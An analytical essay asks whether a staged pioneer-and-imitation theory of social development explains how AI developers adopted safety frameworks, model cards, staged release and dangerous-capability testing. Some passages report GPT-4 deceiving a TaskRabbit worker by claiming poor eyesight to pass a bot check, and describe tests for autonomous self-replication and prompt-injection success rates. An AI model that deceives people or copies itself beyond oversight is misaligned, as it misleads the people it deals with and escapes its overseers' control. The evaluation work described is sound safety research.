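# Does the pioneer-and-imitation model explain how safety practices spread among AI developers?

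## The staged account and the companies it is applied to

The pioneer-and-imitation model is a theory of how new practices take hold in a society. One person or organisation, the pioneer, introduces a new practice. People attached to the old ways resist it, the practice succeeds and wins public approval, others copy it, and it eventually becomes routine. It can be called a "staged account" because much of the theory depends on the stages and their order. The theorists worked on economic development, mostly in India, and had farmers, shopkeepers and software exporters in mind.

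Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence are a new case for the theory. Within a few years, firms that compete hard with one another have adopted similar routines for testing their systems for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. According to the staged account, this happened because one firm led and the rest copied. The firms' own dated documents make it possible to check that explanation.

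### Preparedness, the pioneer and assimilation

Jacobs, Macfarlane and Asokan (1997) set out the theory in *Comprehensive Theory of Social Development*, written for the International Center for Peace and Development, a research body in Napa, California. Jacobs and Cleveland, then president of the World Academy of Art and Science, restated it in *Social Development Theory* (1999), which the journal *Cadmus* has since republished with the two names reversed. Both papers aim to explain events that existing theories handled badly, such as the very fast growth of East Asia and the collapse of output in Eastern Europe after 1990. They attribute development to better organisation. According to the theory, a society only grows when it does more of the same, as Middle Eastern oil exporters did when prices quadrupled in the 1970s, but develops when it finds a better way to organise its work, as people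 did when they gave up nomadic grazing for settled farming. Such new practices arrive in three phases: the society becomes ready, a pioneer acts, and the society absorbs what the pioneer began.

Readiness, or "preparedness", has three parts. The first is surplus energy, because people who need all their energy to stay alive have none left for experiments. Athens, for example, became a trading power after its farmers began to grow more than they needed. The second is awareness of what others are doing, which outsiders sometimes force on a society, as an armed American fleet did when it arrived in Tokyo harbour in the nineteenth century. The third is aspiration. The 1997 paper observes that people copy those they regard as their own kind. French aristocrats thought commerce beneath them, while English aristocrats invested in it. People can also fail to copy those richer than themselves, as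 when small farmers ignore a new crop on a neighbour's land because they think it is out of their reach.

A pioneer is the first to put a practice into use, and need not have invented or proposed it. Jacobs and colleagues include the first industrialist to import a technology, and Henry Ford for popularising mass production. Pioneers share most of their neighbours' beliefs, depart from them in one respect, and express a wish that people in their society already have without knowing it.

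Whether the practice then spreads depends on the neighbours, who may be indifferent or hostile, or may admire the pioneer without copying him. When conditions are right, imitation leads to more imitation. In the late 1970s the owner of a typing service opened the first retail photocopy shop in New Delhi. Rival typing firms quickly did the same, and within three years the business had spread across India. Of all the theory's cases, this is the closest to an industry of competing firms, but the imitation is easy to explain because a typing firm that didn't copy stood to lose its customers.

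Assimilation is slower. The society develops laws, standards and training courses to support the practice. For example, the expansion of European trade in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries brought commercial courts and the joint-stock company, which let many investors pool their money. Later, schools teach the practice and families hand it on. The last step is institutionalisation, when the practice continues without special effort or enforcement.

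### The borewell

In Jacobs and colleagues' account, an adventurous farmer in a poor South Indian village dug its first successful borewell, a narrow shaft drilled down to groundwater. The other farmers refused to follow until they saw how his new wealth raised his standing. Then they all hurried to copy him, and within two years ten surrounding villages had 440 new wells.

*Village Adoption Programme*, by Mother's Service Society, gives a fuller version. The Society, a research institute in Pondicherry, runs a 123-acre rural development project at Ramapuram in Tamil Nadu. The 1997 paper does not name a village, but both accounts report 440 wells in two years, so these are almost certainly the same wells. In 1969 the Society persuaded a large bank to "adopt" Ramapuram and handled 123 crop loans on the bank's behalf. The farmers repaid every loan on time, and the next year the bank also offered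 loans for borewells. The Society had already dug eight wells on its own land, but no farmer would risk digging one until the Society offered to bear the risk for one small farmer. After his well succeeded, another 54 farmers took bank loans and dug wells, and the 440 further wells followed in nearby areas that the loan scheme did not cover.

So the lone adventurer of the 1997 paper had a guarantor. The theory could still be right, because the 440 wells outside the loan scheme look like real imitation, meaning that people took up the practice because others had, and not because the same outside pressure pushed them all. The farmers also ignored eight wells on an institute's land and followed one on a small farmer's plot, which fits the theory's point about likeness. But it fits equally well with the farmers copying for information, since the eight wells showed that there was water and the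 ninth showed that a man with little land could profit from it. In *Social Development Theory*, Cleveland and Jacobs favour status as the explanation, saying that the neighbours felt a competitive pressure to keep up. Neither account of the wells gives evidence that would separate the two motives. The theorists were also not distant observers, since Jacobs is the Society's director of research.

Whatever their motives, the farmers who dug the wells got the water. Their land had brought in less than 200 rupees an acre a year. The Society says average income rose a hundredfold over the next fifteen years, apparently without adjusting for inflation, but even a small fraction of that rise would have repaid the cost of a well. A company that copies a rival's safety test pays for the test, but most of the people the test protects are strangers. Cleveland and Jacobs (1999), in *Human Choice*, compare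 the pioneer's novelty to a favourable mutation, which spreads because it gives an "adaptive advantage". If practices spread for that reason, one that mainly benefits other people is an awkward case for the theory.

### When does resistance come?

Conservative resistance is opposition to a new practice that comes from habit, status or attachment to existing ways. The 1997 paper gives examples. The geographer Cremonini refused to waste his time on Galileo's telescope, and added that looking through it gave him a headache. Villagers in Gascony opposed road building because they expected roads to bring thieves. But the theorists never settled at what stage of a practice's development this resistance arises. The 1997 abstract, a later summary (Mother's Service Society's *Social Development Theory*, by the Society's secretary Ashok Natarajan) and the 1999 restatement each give a different order.

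| Text | Order of events after the pioneer acts |
|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, abstract | imitation, resistance, acceptance, organisation, institution, culture |
| Mother's Service Society (Natarajan) | resistance, success, endorsement, imitation, wider acceptance, organisation, institution |
| Cleveland and Jacobs | imitation, acceptance and formal organisation, institution, cultural values |

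Even the 1997 paper gives the stages in two different orders. Its abstract puts imitation before resistance, but in the body, neighbours scorn the early pioneer before anybody has copied him, and imitation then wears down the conservatives. Cleveland and Jacobs leave resistance out of their summary and concede that the real process is messier than the linear sequence they present.

Whether resistance comes before or after imitation matters for testing the theory, because the same history could support one version and contradict the other. If resistance comes first, a single innovator faces it and overcomes it by succeeding, so opposition should be strongest while the practice has one user. If resistance follows imitation, it is a reaction to the spread of the practice and should grow with the number of adopters. Natarajan's order is the most useful for a test because it has the most implications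 that could be checked. It is also the only one of the three with a separate stage for endorsement, which is public approval by people or bodies that others heed.

Natarajan's examples include two kinds of opposition that the theory describes with one word. John Kay invented the flying shuttle, a device that speeded up weaving, and English weavers who feared for their jobs threatened him until he fled to France. They were defending their wages, whereas Cremonini was defending a habit of mind. Showing the weavers how well the shuttle worked would not have calmed them, because that was why they feared it. A company that refuses, dilutes or withdraws a safety practice because it would lose ground to rivals is nearer to the weavers, and its behaviour deserves a separate name, competitive resistance.

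### Readiness known only afterwards

Preparedness is the weakest part of the theory, because it is hard to think of an outcome that would contradict it. Jacobs and colleagues name some outward signs of surplus energy, such as surplus goods, brisk exchange and a flow of new ideas, but they don't say how much of it a society needs to count as ready. The aspiration that is supposed to drive everything is, by their own description, subconscious. So one can tell that a society was ready only because the new practice caught on. If it failed, they say the pioneer came "too much before his time", and if he forced the change through anyway, they call it a revolution, which they define as premature evolution.

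Ramapuram is a small example of the problem. Farmers there who had refused to dig wells were soon digging them. Perhaps they had become ready, or perhaps somebody else had taken on the risk. The second explanation is simpler, and an outsider can check it. A defender of the staged account could make the same appeal to readiness about AI companies, by saying that any safety practice nobody copied had come too early.

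The other weakness is that the theory rests on illustrations, from Portuguese captains afraid to sail past Cape Bojador to the founding of Federal Express. Jacobs and colleagues chose these cases knowing how each one ended. They do not count the pioneers who failed under similar conditions, and they make no prediction that could turn out wrong. They knew how such a theory could be tested, because they cite Morris and Adelman, who tried five families of development theory against the history of 23 countries between 1850 and 1914 and found that each explained some of the countries and none explained all. Jacobs and colleagues took this as a reason to build a broader theory, but they did not test it the same way.

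Cleveland and Jacobs hold that one process governs individuals, companies and whole societies. But their comparison with business concerns a single company, where one employee tries something and colleagues take it up. A handful of companies in the same market differ from those colleagues because they have no common management and have good reason to watch how a new practice affects each firm's position. The photocopy shops are almost the only evidence that the theory applies to companies in this position.

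### Rogers and the study of diffusion

By then, sociologists had been counting adopters for decades. In 1943 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa, where adoption took more than ten years and most farmers at first planted the new seed on only part of their land. The rural sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 such studies for *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). His model is similar to the staged account and has been tested more.

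Rogers defines diffusion as the spread of news about an innovation from person to person, over time, within a social system. Each potential adopter hears of the innovation, forms an opinion, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use and then looks for confirmation that the decision was right. They can back out at any point. The total number of adopters tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time. A few innovators start, followed by respected early adopters, then the majority, and finally the laggards. Adoption reaches a critical mass somewhere on the steep part of the curve, after which the spread sustains itself.

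How fast an innovation spreads depends partly on the innovation itself. Researchers still use Rogers's list of five relevant qualities, as in *Using diffusion of innovation theory to understand the factors impacting patient acceptance*, a case study of online health services at a primary care clinic. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits with what people already do and value, and complexity is how hard it is to learn. Trialability is whether people can try it before committing to it, and observability is whether others can see its benefit.

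The list may help explain why Ramapuram waited for somebody to carry the risk of the wells, since a farmer can try hybrid corn on one field but cannot try a third of a well. More importantly, an observer can judge these qualities before anyone knows whether a practice will spread, which nobody can do with preparedness. Safety practices seem to do poorly on the last of the five qualities because the benefit of prevention is an event that doesn't happen, and preventive practices tend to spread slowly.

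Rogers's model has gaps too. *RAMESES publication standards*, a guide to reporting reviews of this kind, uses a large review of diffusion research as a worked example. That review confirmed that the qualities of an innovation predict adoption but do not guarantee it. The reviewers found no good evidence for the traits that textbooks ascribe to early and late adopters. They also found almost no studies that focused mainly on whether complex innovations in services last, so Rogers's model, though better tested, offers limited help with the final stage of the staged account.

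### Frontier developers and their safety practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the system can write, program or carry out tasks with other software. Training at the frontier takes so much money and so many specialised chips that few companies can attempt it. These companies compete for many of the same customers and researchers, and each can read what the others publish on the day it appears. It is therefore easy to accept two of the theory's conditions, that the firms know what their rivals announce and that they regard one another as peers.

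A safety practice is a repeatable action that a developer takes to find, reduce or disclose the risks of its models. Many other practices build on the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would help to cause severe harm. The testers start with a harm, such as an amateur making a biological weapon or an intruder taking over a company's network, and work out which steps would normally stop that person. They turn those steps into tasks, such as answering questions about failed laboratory procedures or breaking into a practice network. The model then attempts the tasks, often with extra software tools. Testers sometimes use a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to find out what a determined user could get out of the model. Finally, they compare the model's results with those of human experts, or compare the results of novices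 with and without the model's help.

A high score on a well-made test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because testers with better tools or more patience might have gotten a higher score from the same model.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The core promises are to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. For example, if evaluations show that a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company might have to guard the weights more closely against theft, and add filters that block such help before it releases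 the model. A framework may also set out when to test and who in the company decides. The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the text.

When developers release a new model, they report the tests, the findings and the known faults in a system card. Some firms call it a model card, a name first used for a much shorter document. In a risk report, which is broader, the developer argues how much danger its models pose at a given date and why it considers its safeguards sufficient. In an outside review, people not employed by the developer test the model or check the developer's reasoning. These reviewers may work for a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or a non-profit, such as METR, and they usually depend on the developer for access.

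Safety frameworks are the fairest test of the staged account. They are dated and public, so a reader can compare successive versions to see which company published first, whose wording reappears in other companies' policies, and what a company later removed. Evaluations are harder to trace because a developer can run them for months before mentioning them to anyone.

Preparedness has to drop out of the trial, since nobody has a measure of it that doesn't wait for the outcome. For the other stages, from pioneer to institutionalisation, there is one question each:

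- Who first put the practice into use?
- Did the companies that held back do so from habit, or for fear of losing ground to rivals?
- Whose approval came before the others adopted it?
- Did the later adopters copy the pioneer, or did they all answer the same outside pressure?
- Would the practice continue if nobody enforced it?

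## The pioneer: who started each practice?

The pioneer is the first user of a practice, but the credit often goes to whoever thought of it, made it famous, or used it most in the early years. Jacobs and colleagues do not distinguish these roles. They define the pioneer as someone who "sees, believes in and acts upon an opportunity" that others miss or dare not pursue, which sounds like a first user. But one of their main examples is Henry Ford. By their figures, the average American car-maker built 1,000 to 2,000 cars a year when Ford introduced mass production, and he raised his output to more than a million. Those figures make him the largest early user of mass production, but they don't show that he was the first.

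In AI development, one organisation usually designs a safety practice and another is the first to use it. A non-profit can design a test for dangerous abilities but has no frontier model to run it on, while a company with such a model can adopt a procedure someone else wrote. The pioneers are therefore mostly researchers and non-profits if we count the designers, but mostly companies if we count the first users.

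It is also unclear whether a pioneer has to act alone. Jacobs and colleagues allow for "one or a few", while Mother's Service Society describes a "lone receptive individual". The stricter version is easier to test. It implies that a practice began in one organisation that acted without its peers, so it would be wrong if the practice came from an outside body or from a group of people who carried it from one employer to the next.

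### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (October 2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a standard document of a page or two. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a card has nine sections, which cover, among other things, the model's version and licence, the data used to train and test it, and the ethical questions its makers considered. The most distinctive request was for separate results for different groups of people, so that a buyer could see whether a model worked worse for some of them. Mitchell's group filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects abusive comments.

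Mitchell and colleagues clearly invented model cards. Whether they were also the first to use them depends on how much weight one gives to the two example cards in their paper. One described a comment detector from Perspective API, a real Google service, but the cards were a demonstration and not yet a company's routine practice. By the end of 2019, both Google and OpenAI had published cards for their own models, and OpenAI credited Mitchell's paper.

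Google employed most of the inventors of model cards, but a group of researchers with ties to at least three companies started the practice. Timnit Gebru, one of Mitchell's co-authors, had been at Microsoft earlier in 2018, when she led a similar proposal for documenting training data. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, whose website hosts models that other people upload, and the format spread most widely there. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and lists the aids that help people write them, including a web tool and a guidebook from Hugging Face and a lesson on model cards from Code.org, which teaches programming to schoolchildren.

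Frontier developers kept the idea of a standard document at release, but they used it to report on much more extreme dangers than the unfair errors in ordinary products that had worried Mitchell's group. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, and that September Anthropic (2023) listed model cards among the "current deployment best practices" it promised to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports whether the model could take the steps needed to copy itself to another computer and keep running there. GPT-4o failed in all 100 trials, though it managed some of the smaller steps.

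### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI has a stronger claim to have acted alone in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. Researchers normally published their models in full. OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's staff explained that they feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media.

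OpenAI released the larger versions in steps, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as giving OpenAI time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and giving society time to get used to such models.

Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was silly. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that new humans could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing science. Critics also had a more serious argument, that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims or build defences without the model,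 while a determined group could rebuild it anyway. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own full-sized copy, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

This closely matches how the staged account begins. One organisation departed from a habit its field valued, and its peers ridiculed it. Much of the opposition was conservative resistance, because it defended the custom of open publication, but other critics objected to what they suspected was a publicity stunt.

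The later stages did not follow. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" before it released the full model, but that could mean either that the caution had worked or that there had been little to fear. Rivals did not copy the practice. Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in full in September 2019, and Google did the same in October with one about seven times GPT-2's size. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights twelve days after the company first opened access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI itself changed its method with GPT-3, keeping the weights and selling access to the model.

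So OpenAI alone started the practice, but it hardly spread. The people who had worked on it took the underlying concern to other organizations. Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on OpenAI's report about the GPT-2 release, went to Hugging Face and wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, left to co-found Anthropic.

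### ARC Evals tests GPT-4 and Claude

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also recommended that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who got early access. Auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing their access after an unflattering report. The first well-known outside tests of a frontier model for dangerous abilities had no such board.

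ARC Evals, the team that ran them, was a small project led by Beth Barnes inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit headed by Paul Christiano. The project later became independent as METR. By early 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the team access to their models. ARC Evals was looking for "autonomous replication", meaning that a model could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

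The testers connected a model to software that let it run code and control a web browser, and gave it a task, such as installing another language model on a server. The software then repeatedly prompted the model for its next action. The testers carried out actions that were safe and legal, and simulated the results of those that might do harm. For example, when a model tried to send an email, a researcher replied as the recipient. When the model got stuck, the testers made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could then continue.

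In August 2023 the team published results for four such agents, built from GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched finished three more tasks than an earlier version. ARC Evals was right to call the work a pilot study. OpenAI had not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further), so the tests could have missed abilities that more training would have brought out.

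Most people heard of the tests through OpenAI. Its system card for GPT-4 described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight and got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The story attracted more attention than the testers had expected. In the accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size or training method, partly because of competition, and then committed to "independent auditing". METR has since said that it never meant to present its work as an audit.

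Of all the cases, this one fits the strict idea of a lone pioneer worst. An outside body designed and ran the tests, but it needed access to companies' models, which two rivals gave it at about the same time. The people involved also knew one another well. Christiano and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. Holden Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals, had sat on OpenAI's board. He was also co-head of Open Philanthropy, a funder that recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These ties probably help explain how a new team with experimental methods got to test such valuable models. They also gave sceptics reason to doubt the testers' independence.

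### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

ARC Evals had also begun to think about what companies should do with the results. At first it was exploring the idea of voluntary safety standards and was not sure it would set any. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, ARC Evals described its own design in the post now listed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

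The idea came from the non-profit ARC Evals, although those dates alone would suggest that Anthropic invented it. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the approach, and ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, calls Anthropic's policy "the original example", which is right if that means the first one in force.

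ARC Evals wanted each company to state which dangerous abilities its current protections could not handle, how it would test for them, and what it would do, including pausing development, if they appeared before better protections were ready. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the company kept its promises. Anthropic (2026) calls such conditional promises "if-then" commitments. ARC Evals meant them to appeal to people who expect dangerous models soon, because companies would promise to stop, and also to people who don't, because they wouldn't expect the condition to be met for a long time.

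Anthropic grouped its conditions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The policy covers catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Abilities of the model | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No plausible route to catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
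| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of much use. Anthropic put its own model, Claude 2, here | Protection against opportunistic thieves | Model card, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomous replication | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed, and states only at significant expense | Expert testers try and fail to get dangerous help, and software watches for misuse |
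| ASL-4 and above | Left for later, with a promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model | Left for later | Left for later |

A model reached ASL-3 if it met either condition. For misuse, Anthropic compared the model with what people could already find through search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' models out of the comparison, because otherwise each firm could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. For autonomy, the threshold was a 50% success rate on tasks Anthropic developed in consultation with ARC Evals. A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of what its original training cost could help it reach the threshold, since someone who stole the model could do that work too.

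A model's abilities grow during training and good tests take time, so the policy also needed a safety margin. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed to set the tests so that they would give a warning while the real danger was still a sixfold increase away. A model that only just avoided the warning at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving the company a further increase of about one and a half times in which to act. That margin exists only if the warning really does come a sixfold increase early, and Anthropic could not know that about models nobody had built.

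The next step depended on whether the safeguards for the next level were ready. If they were, staff would switch them on and training would continue. If not, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It might conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a better one and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would tightly restrict access to the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic had a lot of discretion under this process, because it would decide whether its own test had been too cautious even though it wanted to continue training.

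Both designs included a competitor clause, a passage that lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. ARC Evals suggested that a developer might continue its work if it thought that others' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation, as long as it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's clause was narrower. Anthropic reserved a "substantial loosening" for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments first.

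### Who bore the first cost?

The best case for the lone pioneer is that a design does nothing until somebody accepts the drawbacks of using it. ARC Evals had no customers to lose by proposing a pause, but Anthropic did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training. METR acknowledged the danger that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead. Similarly, OpenAI put up with the jokes in 2019. On this view, going first is the hard part, so it doesn't matter how many people contributed to the idea.

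But going first required little of Anthropic at the time. The measures for its existing models overlapped heavily with voluntary commitments that it, OpenAI, Google and others had made at the White House in July 2023, and it assured customers that nothing about Claude would change. The more demanding promises applied to future models, and Anthropic could amend them with its board's approval, as it did in 2026. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would follow, and wrote of a "race to the top" in which competition would push firms to solve safety problems. A firm has less to fear from moving first if it expects others to follow soon. Anthropic still took a risk, since its rivals might not have followed.

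A defender of the theory could accept all this and reply that pioneers were never supposed to be isolated. Jacobs and colleagues call the pioneer a "conscious product of the society", and Mother's Service Society adds that he only appears to be alone. The events of 2023 fit that description well. The White House commitments already included testing for self-replication, and a British minister and a Californian state senator were discussing responsible scaling before ARC Evals published its proposal. ARC Evals was consulting several parties and hoped that more than one developer would have a policy within months. Cleveland and Jacobs hold that society ignores leaders who do not reflect its will. This would explain why OpenAI found so few followers in 2019, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within a year, though Anthropic had some of the same people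 as OpenAI in 2019.

The difference has simpler explanations. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, so warnings about it were easier to believe. Rivals adopting staged release also had to hold back a finished product immediately, while those adopting a safety framework had to hold back a future one only if certain conditions were met. And the claim that every practice has a pioneer means only that somebody was first if a pioneer can be one firm, several firms or a non-profit with connections to all of them.

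Safety frameworks fit the theorists' account of the Green Revolution better than the example of the lone farmer with his borewell. In the 1960s, the Indian government campaigned to get farmers to plant new varieties of wheat and rice. Officials planned the change and set up some 100,000 demonstration plots on farmers' land, and Cleveland and Jacobs count those public leaders as the pioneers. ARC Evals similarly designed a practice for a whole industry, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. But the Indian government also guaranteed farmers a price for their grain, just as Mother's Service Society had carried the risk of the small farmer's well at Ramapuram. ARC Evals could not compensate a company that paused while its rivals kept going, and could offer only a clause that let the company start again.

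## Endorsement: who approves a practice whose success cannot be seen?

In the staged account, a pioneer wins approval through visible success. The neighbours of the small farmer at Ramapuram could see that he had struck water. Anthropic had no such result to show in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to prevent catastrophes that had never happened, mostly with safeguards for models that nobody had built. Even so, within six weeks the British government had included the approach in a collection of "promising ideas" for the whole industry.

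### Why prevention is hard to see

When a safety practice succeeds, the harm it is meant to prevent doesn't occur. Observers then can't tell which practice prevented the harm, or whether it would have occurred without any of them. So it seems they can't approve of a practice because of its results, and the staged account lacks its step from success to endorsement.

Rogers (1983) described the same difficulty in other fields. The third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* deftines a preventive innovation as a new idea that someone adopts to avoid a possible unwanted event. Examples include seat belts, insurance, inoculation and soil conservation. Such ideas spread slowly, partly because the reward comes at some unknown later time, a point that *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) repeats about programmes against addiction. Their results are also hard to observe, so neighbours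 learn little by watching. A driver who wears a seat belt for thirty years without a crash gives nobody a reason to copy him. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-2 in 2019, when it found little misuse but could not show that its caution was the cause.

Prevention can have visible results, though, when similar people without the protection suffer the harm. The fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) describes how the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships in 1601. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died of scurvy by the middle of the voyage. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind compared citrus fruit with five other remedies, and only the men who ate the fruit recovered within days.

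Yet the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. This fits the staged account poorly, because evidence that citrus worked had existed for almost two centuries. Rogers attributes the delay partly to rival remedies, each with its own supporters, and partly to Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine. This suggests that even a clear result needs an endorsement from someone others listen to.

Nobody can repeat Lancaster's trial with AI catastrophes, because they are too rare to count. Unlike his ships, AI companies also share the consequences of each other's failures. If a careless firm's model helped someone start an epidemic, the careful firm's customers would fall ill too.

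One survey provides some evidence against Rogers's view that prevention is unattractive. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, asked people in Finland about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. They expected the preventive side of solar power, its help in limiting climate change, to reduce people's intention to sign up. Instead, it increased that intention, and its effect was larger than that of any other factor they tested. But they recruited people through an electricity company's website and measured intentions rather than purchases. The survey is therefore better evidence that people like prevention in principle than that they will pay for it. AI safety practices also received approval in principle first.

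### Attacks blocked and flaws found

Some AI safeguards have results that outsiders can count. In a prompt injection attack, someone feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' figures on these attacks for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The attackers' success rate fell over that period, though they still got through about half the time when given ten tries. Because the testers know how many attacks they made, these figures are better evidence of how well a safeguard works than a lack of reported incidents, which could just mean that few people attacked.

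People can also see when a test finds a problem before release. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Observers could see that testing had changed what the companies did, but not that it had saved anyone, since the companies were acting on a possibility. Bengio and colleagues still found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

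So observers can approve of some safety practices because of their results. They can judge a filter by the attacks it stops and a test by the flaws it finds. Safety frameworks are harder to judge because their main promise is about what a company will do when its models reach a capability threshold, and in 2023 Anthropic did not think its models had reached the first demanding one. The first endorsers also gave their approval before the evidence from 2024 and 2025 was available.

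### Three rounds of official approval

Governments approved the practice even though its success could not be seen. The Biden administration obtained promises from 15 companies in 2023. The British government asked companies for their policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, and Britain and South Korea secured a broader agreement at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

| Round | What officials asked for | Companies | Deadline |
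|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July and September 2023 | Eight promises, including internal and external testing before release, protection of unreleased weights, and public reports on what models can and cannot do | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | None; the companies agreed to start at once |
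| Bletchley, autumn 2023 | A statement of company policy in nine areas, one of them "responsible capability scaling" | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Before the summit of 1–2 November 2023 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A published safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and a promise not to develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below them | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. Later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax, Nvidia | The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 |

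The White House argued that companies have a responsibility to make sure their products are safe, not that the practices had worked. It made this argument in the July fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration was also preparing an executive order and hoped for legislation. When eight more companies joined, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action".

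The White House approved a text that it had worked out with the companies, according to Global Relay, a compliance firm that also reports on regulation. Their exchanges began after a meeting in May. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a news story carried at the time by the broadcaster KTVZ, reported that officials conceded some firms were already doing some of what they promised. The promise of outside testing was newer, at least as a commitment by all seven companies. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, explained the hurry by saying that the technology was moving faster than anything they had seen before. Because speed was the priority, waiting for results before approving the commitments would have made little sense.

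The British government came closer to endorsing safety frameworks as such. In September 2023, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), with 42 practices for comparison. Its section on responsible capability scaling contains most of ARC Evals' design, including preparations to pause.

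The approval was hesitant. The paper mandated nothing and warned that some of the practices might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable". In the press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI. Its main argument for publication was that openness would increase public trust, which would lead more people to use AI.

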